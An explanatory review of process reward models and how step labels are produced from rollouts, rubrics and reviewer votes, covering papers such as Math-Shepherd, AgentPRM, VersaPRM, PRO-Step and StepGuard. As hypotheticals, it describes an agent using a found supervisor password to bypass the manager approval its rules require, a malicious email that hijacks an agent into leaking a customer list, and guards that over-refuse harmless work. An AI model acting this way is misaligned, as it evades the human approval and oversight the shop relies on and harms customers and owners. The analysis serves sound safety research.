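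The resulting PRM gave modest gains over an ORM without requiring human labels. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek 67B make 256 attempts at each MATH problem and used the PRM to score each attempt by its lowest-scoring step. The PRM picked a right answer 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for taking the most common answer. Training a smaller model, Mistral 7B, with the PRM raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when training with an ORM.

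With eight completions, both hard and soft labels are rough. If the completer has a 10% chance of succeeding from some step, at least one of the eight completions will succeed 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), so the hard label will be 1 more often than 0. The soft label is more accurate in this case but is noisy in the middle of the range. If the true chance of success is 50%, then 29% of the time the soft label will be at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. More completions make soft labels less noisy but hard labels more lenient, because each extra completion is another chance for a success.

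### Correct steps and promising steps

A rollout label estimates the chance of eventual success, which can differ from a step's correctness even in algebra. In the earlier example, a model solving 3(x − 2) = 12 wrongly wrote 3x − 2 = 12, then 3x = 18, and reached the right answer of 6 through two mistakes. Most completions from the first line would end at x = 14/3, but if one of the eight corrected the mistake, the hard label would be 1. The second line does not follow from the first, yet almost every completion from it would reach 6, so both of its labels would be close to 1. Conversely, a correct first step in a hard problem gets a label of 0 if the completer is too weak to finish the problem.

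Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their definition introduces some noise. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the problem is more basic. A PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, but training it on rollout labels in effect makes it a value model, which predicts whether the attempt will succeed.

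They measured the difference by training 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from different sources. For one comparison, they labelled the same 860,000 solutions both by rollouts and by having a larger Qwen model judge each step. They also trained PRMs on PRM800K's human labels and on the data from Wang and colleagues. The F1 scores in the table again combine how well a PRM finds errors with how well it passes sound solutions.

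| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Error-finding F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Wang and colleagues) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Zhang and colleagues) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human graders (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error-finding, with less than a third as many solutions as the larger rollout dataset. The two datasets also contained different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Labels from the model judge and from the second set of rollouts covered the same solutions, so the 6.4-point gap between them comes from the labels.

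The averages don't show how much the results depended on difficulty. On grade-school problems, rollout labels from Zhang and colleagues gave the best F1, at 74.0, against 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, rollout labels gave 19.8, against 44.3 for human labels and 36.1 for the judge. The PRM trained on rollout labels wrongly found an error in almost half of the correct Omni-MATH solutions. That would be expected if the completer often failed from correct steps on hard problems, and the researchers blame the method's heavy dependence on the completer. Rollout labels may have the same problem for agents, since developers most want step labels for long tasks that models often fail.

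In best-of-8 selection, the three sources ranked in the reverse order, with rollout labels first and human labels last. This is weak evidence in favor of rollouts, because the three scores lie within one percentage point and all are below the 66.2% achieved by taking the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how best-of-8 is scored. A selected attempt counts as a success if its final answer is right, so a PRM gains nothing by rejecting an attempt that reached the right answer through bad steps. They also found that existing PRMs often gave their lowest score to the step containing the final answer, which suggests that these PRMs had partly turned into ORMs.

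To address this, the researchers kept a solution only if the rollouts and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the solutions remained, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. In a larger dataset, hard labels worked substantially better than soft ones after filtering, though the choice had mattered little before. That makes sense if the aim is to predict correctness, because a line of algebra is either right or wrong, even if it leads to success half the time.

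### Checking rollout labels for software tests

Rollout labels can be used outside mathematics with little change if a program can check the result. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied them to writing software tests. The model receives a programming problem and a faulty solution, and must produce an input on which the faulty program goes wrong, together with the output a correct program would give. It works in three steps: analysing the bug, designing the test and predicting the output. The researchers check the result by running the test on the faulty program and on a correct one.

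They complete the work eight times from each step and compare the success rate with the rate before the step:

label = 1 if (success rate after the step) / (success rate before it) ≥ 0.9, otherwise 0

If half of the completions succeeded before a step and three in eight succeed after it, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so the step gets 0. With eight completions, this threshold means that a step gets 1 only if the success rate did not fall. The first step, and any step before which no completion succeeded, needs a success rate of at least 0.5 after it to get 1. Under this rule, the label depends on how the step changed the success rate, whereas the ordinary soft label is high even for a useless step if the work before it was good.

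Gan and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge every step, and kept only the 23,100 of 55,200 trajectories (42%) on which it agreed with the rollouts throughout. The Qwen researchers had kept about 40% of their mathematics solutions under a similar rule. In both fields, rollouts and direct judgement of the steps often disagreed, though some of the disagreement must come from mistakes by the judges.

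Gan and colleagues then checked 450 labels by hand, from 150 examples held out of training. They left 404 unchanged and corrected 46, a disagreement rate of about 10%. This is encouraging, but it probably understates the errors a little, because the researchers were reviewing existing labels, and a person who sees a proposed label may accept it in a doubtful case. Grading the same steps independently would be a stricter test. The researchers do not specify whether the 450 labels had already passed the model judge. If they had, the 10% applies only to the labels left after the researchers discarded more than half of the data, and the error rate of unfiltered rollout labels could be much higher.

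The PRM trained on the filtered labels agreed with the corrected labels on 77.1% of steps. Using its scores to train a 7-billion-parameter test-writing model raised the share of fully successful tests from 25.2% to 27.7% on the main benchmark, or 11 more tasks out of 437. To limit reward hacking, the PRM's scores counted only when the finished test worked.

### Replaying an agent's task

For agents, some researchers consider the chance of success a better target than correctness. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM* that an agent's actions have no clear-cut correctness. An agent that clicks on the wrong link can go back and lose almost nothing. An agent that wants to comment on a page may have to leave it to log in, which is necessary even though it looks like a step away from the goal. They think actions should be judged by how close the agent is to the goal and whether the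 latest action brought it closer. If so, a value model would be suitable for guiding an agent, even though it was unsuitable for checking algebra.

The first of two methods named AgentPRM comes from Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*. An agent attempts the same task many times from the beginning, and the label of an action is the average reward over all the attempts in which the agent took that action in the same situation:

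Q(s, a) = average over attempts passing through (s, a) of (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

Here s is everything the agent has seen and done before step t, a is the action it takes at that step, and r is the reward from the environment, which normally arrives only at the end. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and success earns a reward of 1, the label is the share of those attempts that succeeded, like the soft label in Math-Shepherd.

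Choudhury tested this in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, and the game automatically checks whether it succeeded. Choudhury had a 3-billion-parameter model play 10,000 games, used them to produce labels for a PRM, and then trained the model against that PRM. After three rounds, the model's success rate on 134 unfamiliar games had risen from 64.9% to 88.1%. Letting the PRM choose among 16 possible actions at each turn raised it to 91.0%.

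Starting each attempt from the beginning avoids having to restore the game to a particular moment. However, averaging helps only when the same situation recurs, and relatively few did even in ALFWorld. When a situation occurs only once, its label depends on a single attempt, so even a correct step gets 0 if that attempt fails. In a conversation with a customer, hardly any situation would recur word for word, so most labels would have this problem.

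Choudhury also proposes InversePRM, which needs no report of success. It trains a PRM to score an expert's actions higher than the agent's own. In ALFWorld, the agent's success rate reached 86.6% after two rounds, close to the expert's 91.0%, while imitating the same expert gave 63.4%. The method still depends on a judgment of success, because someone has to choose an expert who does the task well. In this experiment, the expert was another model, trained with help from GPT-4o. Learning from an expert could be an advantage for value-laden tasks. If the expert always asks before editing a customer's record, a PRM can learn to prefer asking even when no automatic check rewards it. But ALFWorld has no tasks of this kind, so the experiment does not test that.

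### Promise and progress from a single run

The method of Xi and colleagues gives each action two values:

promise: Q(sₜ, aₜ) = expected final reward after taking action aₜ

progress: A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

If an agent's chance of finding the right product rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when it opens a search page, the action has a promise of 0.7 and a progress of 0.3. The PRM learns to predict promise, and its training also penalises errors in the predicted change in promise from one step to the next. The formula for progress assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. That holds in a simple game, but customers may answer the same question differently on different days.

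Xi and colleagues avoid repeated runs by using temporal-difference estimation, a technique from reinforcement learning. They take one run and track how the PRM's own estimate of success changes from step to step. The label for a step is the estimate before it plus the later changes, with more distant changes counting less.

For example, suppose that the estimate is 0.5 before a step, 0.6 after it and 0.4 after the next one, and that the run then succeeds, which counts as 1. The three changes are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.6. If each further step reduces the weight by a factor of 0.95, the label is

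0.5 + 0.1 − 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95² × 0.6 ≈ 0.95

If the run had failed, the last change would have been −0.4 and the label about 0.05. In a short run, the label therefore depends mostly on how that one run ended. Over 30 steps, the outcome's weight falls to about a fifth, so the labels of early steps depend more on the PRM's estimates, which may be wrong.

The researchers tested the PRM in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and in two games, BabyAI and TextCraft. All three environments report how well the agent did. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model generated eight actions at each point, and the PRM's scores determined which eight partial runs to continue.

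| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| ORM | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| PRM for promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| PRM for promise and progress | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Adding progress helped a great deal in WebShop and TextCraft but hardly at all in BabyAI. Using a PRM to continue eight partial runs side by side requires eight copies of the environment, so a developer needs a simulation even if the PRM learned from single runs.

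### Scores without any replay

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, point out that agents take actions such as sending e-mails and deleting files, which nobody can undo in order to try again. They therefore avoid replay altogether. Their score, which they call progress advantage, compares two versions of the same model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it:

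A(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives to an action, π_ref is the probability given by the earlier version, and β is a positive constant. If training raised the probability of an action from 0.1 to 0.3, the score is β log 3, or about 1.1β. If training lowered it from 0.2 to 0.05, the score is about −1.4β. Reinforcement learning should make an action more likely when it tends to lead to reward, so the change in probability should indicate how good the action was during training. The researchers compute the score for each token (a word or part of a word) and combine the results for each step and each trajectory.

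Oh and colleagues prove that the score equals the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the model's average action in that situation. Unlike the progress formula above, this result holds when the environment responds unpredictably. The proof assumes that the trained model is the best possible one for its training objective. They concede that this assumption is hard to check for released models, because companies seldom publish training details.

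They generated eight attempts per task and chose the one with the best score. The results for Qwen3.5-9B were as follows.

| Method of choosing | BFCL | WebShop | AgentDojo | τ²-Bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the eight | 38.5% | 26.4% | 89.0% | 64.8% |
| One attempt without random variation | 42.5% | 21.0% | 94.8% | 60.0% |
| Progress advantage | 42.5% | 42.0% | 91.8% | 72.0% |
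| Perfect choice among the eight | 48.0% | 49.0% | 94.8% | 78.0% |

On average, progress advantage reached 62.1%, compared with 54.7% for a random choice and 54.9% for the better of two PRMs trained on mathematics. Most of the gain came from WebShop and the airline tasks. On the other two benchmarks, a single attempt without random variation did as well as progress advantage or better. For each task, the researchers used whichever way of combining token scores worked best, which somewhat inflates the results, although they report that one fixed way still beat the alternatives.

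In a controlled test, they trained a small model themselves so that they knew the right earlier version to compare it with. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the score based on that version picked a successful run out of 128 every time. When they used a different early version, as a developer working with a released model might have to, the score beat a random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended 80% of the time, the score fell far short of a perfect choice whichever version they used.

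The success signal behind these scores is whatever the company rewarded during training. If it rewarded finished tasks and gave little weight to how the model finished them, the score will favour actions that finish tasks. The score can sometimes reflect rules as well. In one of the airline examples, it rewarded an agent for refusing a cancellation that the written rules did not allow. But a developer who uses the score relies on value judgements that the company made and may never have published.

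### What replay requires

Direct replay, as in Math-Shepherd, requires an environment that the developer can restore to its state after each step. For a written solution, the developer only has to copy the text. For a coding agent, the developer can save a snapshot of the files and copy it eight times. But if the online shop's agent e-mails a customer to say that her refund is refused, the developer can restore only the order database. The customer has read the message and may have already called her bank, so she can't react to it eight times as if it were new. The developer could replace her with a simulated customer, but the labels would then depend on how well the simulation predicts real customers.

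Replay also needs a completer that finishes the task sometimes but not always. If all completions fail, or all succeed, every step gets the same label. For this reason, Gan and colleagues discarded any task on which all eight trial attempts had the same result. The labels also depend on the completer's behavior. If it never waits for replies, a step that asks a question will get a low label, however sensible the question.

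Finally, these methods need a way to recognise success. Single-run estimates and progress advantage reduce the need for replay, but both still depend on a reward at some earlier point. In WebShop, the reward is based on how closely the chosen product matches the one described in the instructions, and in software testing it is based on what two programs print. Both are reasonable measures of whether the agent did the task, but an agent could earn full reward while doing something it had no right to do.

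### A shortcut that scores higher than asking

Suppose a customer wants to change the address on an order that the shop has already packed. The written rules require a manager's approval for this. The agent can ask a manager, or it can use a supervisor's password it found in an old support ticket. The developer counts an attempt as successful if the database shows the new address an hour later. The developer runs eight completions from each choice, and those that begin with asking often fail because the manager replies too late.

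| | Uses the password | Asks the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Successful completions | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hard label | 1 | 1 |
| Soft label | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Progress, if promise was 0.5 before | +0.375 | −0.125 |
| Label relative to the previous step | 1 | 0 |

Hard labels score the two choices equally, and soft labels favour the unauthorised shortcut. The measures designed to credit a step for what it changed are worse, because they penalise asking for permission. Each number is a fair estimate of the chance that the address will change, so sampling error isn't the cause, and running more completions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong preference.

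The developer could subtract a penalty whenever a check detects the misuse of the password. If success is worth 1 and the check catches the shortcut with probability 0.1, asking gets the higher expected label only if

0.875 − 0.1 × penalty < 0.375

so the penalty must exceed 5, or five times the value of completing the task. If the check caught only one case in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed 50. Even a large enough penalty works only on average. With a detection rate of 0.1, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight completions triggers the penalty (0.9⁸), and the shortcut then keeps its label of 0.875.

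Rare harm is harder to catch because it is usually missing from the sample. Suppose that changing a packed order without approval sends a parcel to the wrong person 1% of the time. The probability that eight completions include no such error is 0.99⁸, or about 0.92. The developer would need 299 completions for that step to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. A 30-step trajectory would then need 8,970 completions instead of 240, and they would help only if the success check recorded the misdirected parcel as a failure.

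## Labels written from rules and rubrics, and steps on which people disagree

To label steps from rules, a developer generally writes down what a good step looks like, has a person or a model compare each step with that description, and trains on the resulting labels. For example, a grader who knows that the online shop requires a manager's approval can mark the use of the supervisor's password as wrong without replaying the task or waiting to see which address ends up in the database. The procedure doesn't require an answer key, although researchers have mostly tried it on questions that have one.

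### Scoring a step against principles

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, trained agents that answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. A step consists of the agent's reasoning, its search query and the text that comes back. No answer key exists for a search query, since many different queries could find the same fact, so a grader model scores each step against written principles. The three main ones are whether the agent correctly extracts information from what it has found, whether its query is right, and whether it is right to search or to stop searching. The grader can add principles that suit the step. It gives points for each one, and the step score is

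step score = points given / points available

A step with four points out of six therefore scores 0.67. A step that breaks the formatting rules scores 0 whatever its content.

In one example, the question is whether King Diamond or Bob Marley comes from Europe. The agent wrote from memory that King Diamond is a German-born singer, then searched for the word "query" and got a page about Quaker spiritual exercises. It later gave the right answer, "King Diamond". The grader gave the first step one point out of six because the search was useless, but it also wrote that the agent had correctly identified where both musicians came from. King Diamond is Danish. None of the three main principles covers statements that an agent makes from memory, which may be why the grader missed the error.

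The researchers then combine the step score with the outcome, which is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise:

training reward for a step = step score + outcome − 1

| Step score | Reward if the final answer is right | Reward if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 1 of 6 | 0.17 | −0.83 |

The search for "query" earns 0.17 because the attempt ended well, while a flawless search in a failed attempt earns nothing. Xu and colleagues designed the reward this way to prevent an agent from collecting reward for tidy steps that never lead to an answer, and it made training more stable. On three sets of questions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward answered 49.1% correctly on average, compared with 38.4% when trained with the raw step scores alongside the outcome.

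The formula needs an outcome, though, and the "non-verifiable" in the paper's title applies only to the steps. All seven test sets have reference answers, and the researchers count exact matches. A customer's complaint has no reference answer, so a developer would have to drop the outcome term or replace it with a grader's overall opinion, and either change would leave the reward without an outside check.

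The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 37.5% across the seven sets with this method, compared with 32.7% with the best method that rewarded only final answers. The gain was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, from 38.1% to 40.0%. When the researchers replaced their own step grader with general-purpose models, the larger model reached at most 34.9%, so poor step scores led to worse results than rewarding only final answers.

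It is less clear that their grader judges steps well. On a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built, it was right 61.3% of the time, against 59.0% for the same model before training. About half of the trajectories had good intermediate steps, so guessing would be right about half the time. Some of the grader's advantage in training probably came from reliability rather than judgement, because the general-purpose models produced a usable score only 70% to 90% of the time. One of them, with 235 billion parameters, often answered the question instead of grading the step.

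### When hard to check counts as wrong

A developer who writes a rubric also has to decide how to treat steps that the grader cannot easily check. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a PRM for 14 areas of college study, including mathematics, law and philosophy. One Llama model wrote solutions to multiple-choice questions, and a larger one looked for the first bad step in each, using three grades inspired by PRM800K's.

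A GOOD step is correct, fits its context and takes a sensible direction, and the grader can verify it from common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference. An OK step is correct and verifiable but adds little. A BAD step is incorrect, irrelevant, unproductive or hard to verify, which includes any step that would take "extensive effort (e.g., detailed calculations or obscure references)" to check. The researchers convert GOOD and OK to 1 and BAD to −1 in the training data, and discard everything after the first BAD step.

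This rubric rewards steps for being easy to check. Suppose the zip on an imported coat breaks after 14 months. One agent looks up the law in the customer's country and correctly tells her she is entitled to a free repair. Another offers her a 10% voucher, which the shop's rules allow. A grader might need an hour to confirm the legal claim but only a few seconds for the voucher. Under this rubric, the legal advice gets −1 and the voucher gets 1, even though the legal advice was more useful to her.

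The rule is defensible because a grader who cannot verify a claim has little basis for calling it correct, and penalising obscure steps encourages a model to explain itself. But the label −1 then means either "false" or "too much work to check", and a developer who has only the labels cannot tell which. A separate label for unverified steps would distinguish the two cases, and the developer could pay an expert to check those steps.

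The resulting PRM helped in most subjects. Zeng and colleagues tested it by having a model write 16 solutions to each question and taking a vote among their answers, with each solution weighted by its lowest step score. The table compares this with an unweighted vote and with a vote weighted by the scores of a PRM trained on PRM800K.

| Subject | Unweighted vote | Mathematics PRM | VersaPRM | Gain from VersaPRM |
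|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 67.2% | 68.9% | 6.5 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 7.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | 61.5% | 64.9% | 6.3 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 75.7% | 80.0% | 4.6 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | 62.3% | 64.5% | 2.9 |
| Law | 35.9% | 36.3% | 43.9% | 7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 4.3 |
| History | 49.2% | 49.4% | 50.7% | 1.5 |

The mathematics PRM barely improved on an unweighted vote outside mathematics and science. VersaPRM gained most in law, but still got more than half of the law questions wrong. Its gain in history amounts to about two questions, because each subject had at most 150. Training on varied subjects seems to explain the improvement. Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM on mathematics solutions and another on an equally large random selection from all subjects, and the second did better in mathematics as well as elsewhere.

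The law and philosophy questions were multiple-choice, with one accepted answer each. Testing a PRM on what a statute requires, or on what follows from a philosopher's argument, does not show whether it can judge a value-laden decision on which informed people disagree.

The accepted answers also mattered for the labels. The larger Llama model was given the right answer while grading. Researchers checked its grading on solutions to 30 questions and agreed with it on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had faulted. They then removed both the answer and the definitions of the grades, and agreement fell to 7% for the solutions it had originally passed and 62% for the others. The test can't separate the effects of the two changes, and 7% of 30 solutions is only two. Still, the size of the drop suggests that the written rubric would not be enough without the answer, and a value-laden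 task has no accepted answer to give the grader.

### Rules about evidence

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, also label the steps of agents that search for answers, but their rules are stricter about evidence. The grader, a model called QwQ-32B, sees the right answer and labels every step GOOD or BAD, with BAD as the default. Six rules tell it what to look for:

- The agent must not confuse people, things or relations.
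- A search must be specific and bring back something relevant, or try a new approach after a failure.
- Reasoning must extract something useful from the documents or identify a definite gap.
- The answer must follow from the documents.
- After a failed search, the agent must try a meaningfully different one.
- The agent must not answer before it has searched successfully.

The grader must also treat any claim that the documents don't support as invented, even if the claim is true. Under these rules, the statement that King Diamond was born in Germany would be BAD, and so would the final answer, since the agent never found any evidence for it. The label therefore records whether the agent based a step on evidence it had found, rather than whether the step is correct in the usual sense. A grader can check for that evidence by reading the trajectory. Such a label is often what a developer wants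 for factual questions, but it penalises an agent that correctly answers an easy question from memory.

The researchers labelled 109,664 steps this way. To check the labels, team members graded 50 trajectories under the same rules and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps. If they used the two labels about as often as the model did, they would agree on 54% of steps by chance, and kappa would be about 0.65. Because the graders' team wrote the rules, this agreement mainly measures whether the model applies the rules as the team intended. Outsiders might read the rules differently or object to them.

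The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel 500 steps under the same rules, with one unusable result.

| Type of step | Steps | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77.1% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning without a search | 50 | 56.0% | 0.12 |

The two models agreed most on final answers, where the answer key helps most. On reasoning steps they agreed little more than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how subjective it is to decide whether a line of reasoning adds "new useful information". They point out that such steps make up only about 0.5% of their data, so the disagreement matters little there. But a customer-service agent might do much of its important work in such steps, for example when it weighs a deadline against a customer's reasons for missing it. The low agreement suggests that graders could disagree on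 those decisions too, but it comes from a small sample of 50 and doesn't measure how they would do there.

Including the PRM's verdicts when choosing training examples raised the average share of exactly correct answers across five test sets from 32.7% to 34.5%. This result used a weight of 0.3 for the verdict, so it counted for much less than the outcome. At a weight of 0.5, the average fell to 31.4%, below the result without a PRM, and at 1 it was 33.4%. With results this uneven, a developer could not safely assume that the best weight here would suit another task.

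A rubric's scope also limits where its labels are useful. Kim and colleagues used VersaPRM to pick the best of up to 128 attempts at search tasks. Its choices got worse as the number of attempts grew, and were often worse than the most common answer. According to the researchers, this happens because VersaPRM checks whether reasoning is coherent but not whether the documents support it, so it gives high scores to plausible fabrications.

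### Written rules and shared judgments

The graders so far have judged searches, facts and reasoning. Rules about what an agent may do raise a further difficulty, because a label needs different support depending on whether people agree on what a rule says, agree on what is right without any rule, or disagree about what is right even when they know all the facts.

The password shortcut breaks a written rule, and even a grader who finds the rule pointless can see that. A program can sometimes check such a rule, for instance by comparing a refund date with a delivery date. Other rules require interpreting the situation, and their labels have to describe what the agent did rather than how dangerous its surroundings were.

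*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation explicit. StepGuard is a small model that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. It uses a general list of risks rather than one company's rules, and gives up to four outputs: whether the behaviour is safe, whether a source of risk is present, what type of source it is, and, where relevant, which step is unsafe.

An e-mail to the shop might contain a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The agent behaves safely if it ignores the instruction and answers the customer's question, even though the source of risk is present, and unsafely if it sends the list. A grader that confused the presence of risk with unsafe behaviour would penalise an agent for receiving a malicious e-mail, and some earlier guard models seem to make a similar mistake. One of them, AgentDoG, recognised 98.8% of unsafe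 steps but only 26.5% of safe ones.

StepGuard learns the distinction from contrasting examples. The researchers had a model write a task in which exactly one planned action is unsafe, and play it out up to that point. The model then wrote three continuations, in which the agent takes the unsafe action, refuses, or recognises the risk and finds a safe way to carry on. A fourth example uses the same tools in a harmless task, so that StepGuard does not learn to treat the tools themselves as unsafe. A program checks each example's format and the source of the details in each tool call, such as whether an account number came from the user or from a tool's output. Another model then checks that the scenario makes sense.

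In reinforcement learning, StepGuard receives a reward of 0.5 for correctly judging whether the behaviour is safe, and another 0.5 for naming the right type of risk, but only if the first judgement was right. Early in training, it too often judged safe behaviour to be unsafe, with 91.1% accuracy on unsafe behaviour and 69.3% on safe behaviour. The researchers therefore gave more weight to whichever kind it was getting wrong more often, and accuracy changed to 86.4% on unsafe behaviour and 78.4% on safe behaviour.

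StepGuard was tested on two sets of individual steps, one from tasks that contain outside text meant to hijack the agent and the other from tasks that involve openly harmful requests.

| Grader | Accuracy, hijacking attempts | Accuracy, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard (4 billion parameters) | 95.7% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | 94.6% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.9% | 68.8% |
| TS-Guard (7 billion) | 91.7% | 76.2% |
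| LlamaGuard 3 (8 billion) | 73.0% | 82.2% |

At least 71% of the steps in the hijacking set are safe, so LlamaGuard's score of 73.0% is hardly better than marking every step safe. Recognising a hijacking attempt requires comparing an action with what the user asked for, and StepGuard is good at that. It also correctly judged 82 of 100 complete runs from another source, which people had checked by hand. But models wrote the training labels, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may contain those models' biases and errors. The test on the 100 runs measured the finished grader's accuracy and did not check the training labels.

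When StepGuard screened an agent's actions, the rate of successful hijackings fell from 25.1% to 1.2% on one benchmark, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. If a guard blocks harmless actions this often, a policy model trained on its labels could learn to refuse ordinary work.

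People mostly agree about openly harmful requests. The shop's rules may not mention lying about a return deadline to avoid paying a refund, but almost any reviewer would call it wrong. Examples can convey such judgments without a written rule for each one. When Zheng and colleagues added 1,000 examples of harmful intent to StepGuard's training, its accuracy on harmful requests rose by 8.3 points, to about 82%.

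More graders also help when people share a judgment. If each of five graders independently reaches the shared view 80% of the time, a majority will reach it 94% of the time. Disagreement in this case is mostly error, and a developer can reduce that error with clearer instructions, more time or a larger panel.

### Six reviewers against four

None of this resolves the case of the coat returned three days late because the customer's father was in hospital. Suppose that all reviewers know the facts and have thought about them, and that 60% would approve the refund while 40% would call it unfair to customers who met the deadline. A randomly drawn panel of five would approve the refund by majority 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 would do so about 98% of the time. The larger panel gives a more stable label, but 40% of reviewers would still consider the refund unfair.

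How a developer turns such votes into labels can matter more than the votes themselves. Suppose six of ten reviewers approve each of the five steps in attempt D. In attempt E, all ten approve four steps, but nine object to the fifth. The developer can label each step with the majority's view (1 or 0) or with the share of reviewers who approve. The developer can then score each attempt by multiplying its labels, as with PRM800K, or by taking the lowest, as with VersaPRM.

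| | Attempt D | Attempt E |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approving each step | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 1 |
| Majority labels, multiplied | 1 | 0 |
| Proportional labels, multiplied | 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Lowest proportional label | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Majority labels give attempt D the same perfect score as an attempt that nobody objected to. A PRM trained on these labels learns to rate steps as correct with high confidence even when 40% of reviewers reject them. If the same four reviewers objected every time, the agent could go against their view at every step without lowering its score.

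Proportional labels record the split among reviewers, but multiplying them creates a different problem. Attempt D's product of 0.08 ranks it below attempt E, in which the agent did something that nine out of ten reviewers rejected. The product can also be mistaken for the share of people who would accept the whole attempt. If the same six reviewers approved every step, 60% accept all of attempt D. If the objections were spread evenly, every reviewer objected to two of the five steps and nobody accepts it all. Multiplication gives the right share only if approvals of different steps are independent, and people's values make that unlikely. The product also has no single fact to estimate here, unlike in a derivation, which is either sound or not.

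Taking the lowest share avoids the odd ranking, but it would give the same score of 0.6 to an attempt with one disputed step and an attempt with 20. All of these labels also ignore how strongly people feel. For example, six reviewers may consider a step slightly better than the alternative while four consider it a serious wrong.

Disagreement among graders often disappears before anyone calculates a score. Xu and colleagues had two models score every step in their benchmark, then removed about 15% of the data because the scores differed by more than 0.4. They converted the remaining scores to "good" or "bad", using the average of 0.652 as the dividing line. Removing disagreements is sensible for search queries, because a large difference probably means that one of the models made a mistake. On disputed values, the same filter would remove the steps that most need attention, and the remaining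 data would suggest that graders agree. Having two annotators discuss a step until they settle on one label, as in AgentProcessBench, can have a similar effect. With a single model grader, there is no disagreement to record. Running it repeatedly measures its consistency, which can be high even if half of the public would disagree with it.

The simplest remedy is to store all the reviewers' votes and decide later how to summarize them. A developer could then see whether the same people object each time, and could send contested steps to a person instead of training on them.

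### Labels relative to a rule set or a group

A common reply to disagreement is that a label need not be right for everyone. It can record whether a step complies with the shop's returns rules, or whether most of a named group of customers approves of it. Reviewers who disagree about the late refund can still agree that it breaks the 30-day rule. A developer could then store compliance and approval separately, much as StepGuard separates unsafe behaviour from the source of risk.

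A claim about compliance or about a group's opinion can be true or false, so other people can check it, and readers no longer mistake a high score for general approval. Two shops with different rules could label the same trajectories differently. A developer could also give the PRM the rules along with each step, then change the rules without collecting new labels.

There is some evidence that a grader can handle categories missing from its training data. Zheng and colleagues trained a version of StepGuard on only two of eight sources of risk and tested it on the other six. It reached 74.9% accuracy, close to the 76.8% of a version trained on all eight, while the untrained model scored 49.6%. But all eight categories reflect the same idea of what counts as safe, so this test doesn't show whether a grader can follow an unfamiliar rule that contradicts its training labels, which would be harder.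 Xu and colleagues put their main principles in the grader's instructions, where a developer could replace them, but they also trained and tested the grader with only one set of principles.

Reviewers must still interpret the rules a label names. If the shop allows late returns "in exceptional circumstances", they must decide whether a parent's stay in hospital is exceptional, and they may split six to four again. Members of a group can also disagree, so a label for "customers" may hide the same minority as before. Written rules also leave gaps, as with the cancelled hold on the last coat. A label based on the buyer's approval would not fill that gap, because nobody asked the shopper who lost the coat.

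The developer must choose whose rules or approval will guide the agent. The choice can vary by customer for some steps, since one may prefer blunt replies and another gentle ones. But if two shoppers want a shop's only coat, the agent can't both keep one shopper's hold on it and cancel that hold for the other. Separate labels for the two shoppers would show that their interests conflict, but someone with authority would still have to decide which label counts.

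## Steps whose harm appears later or only in combination

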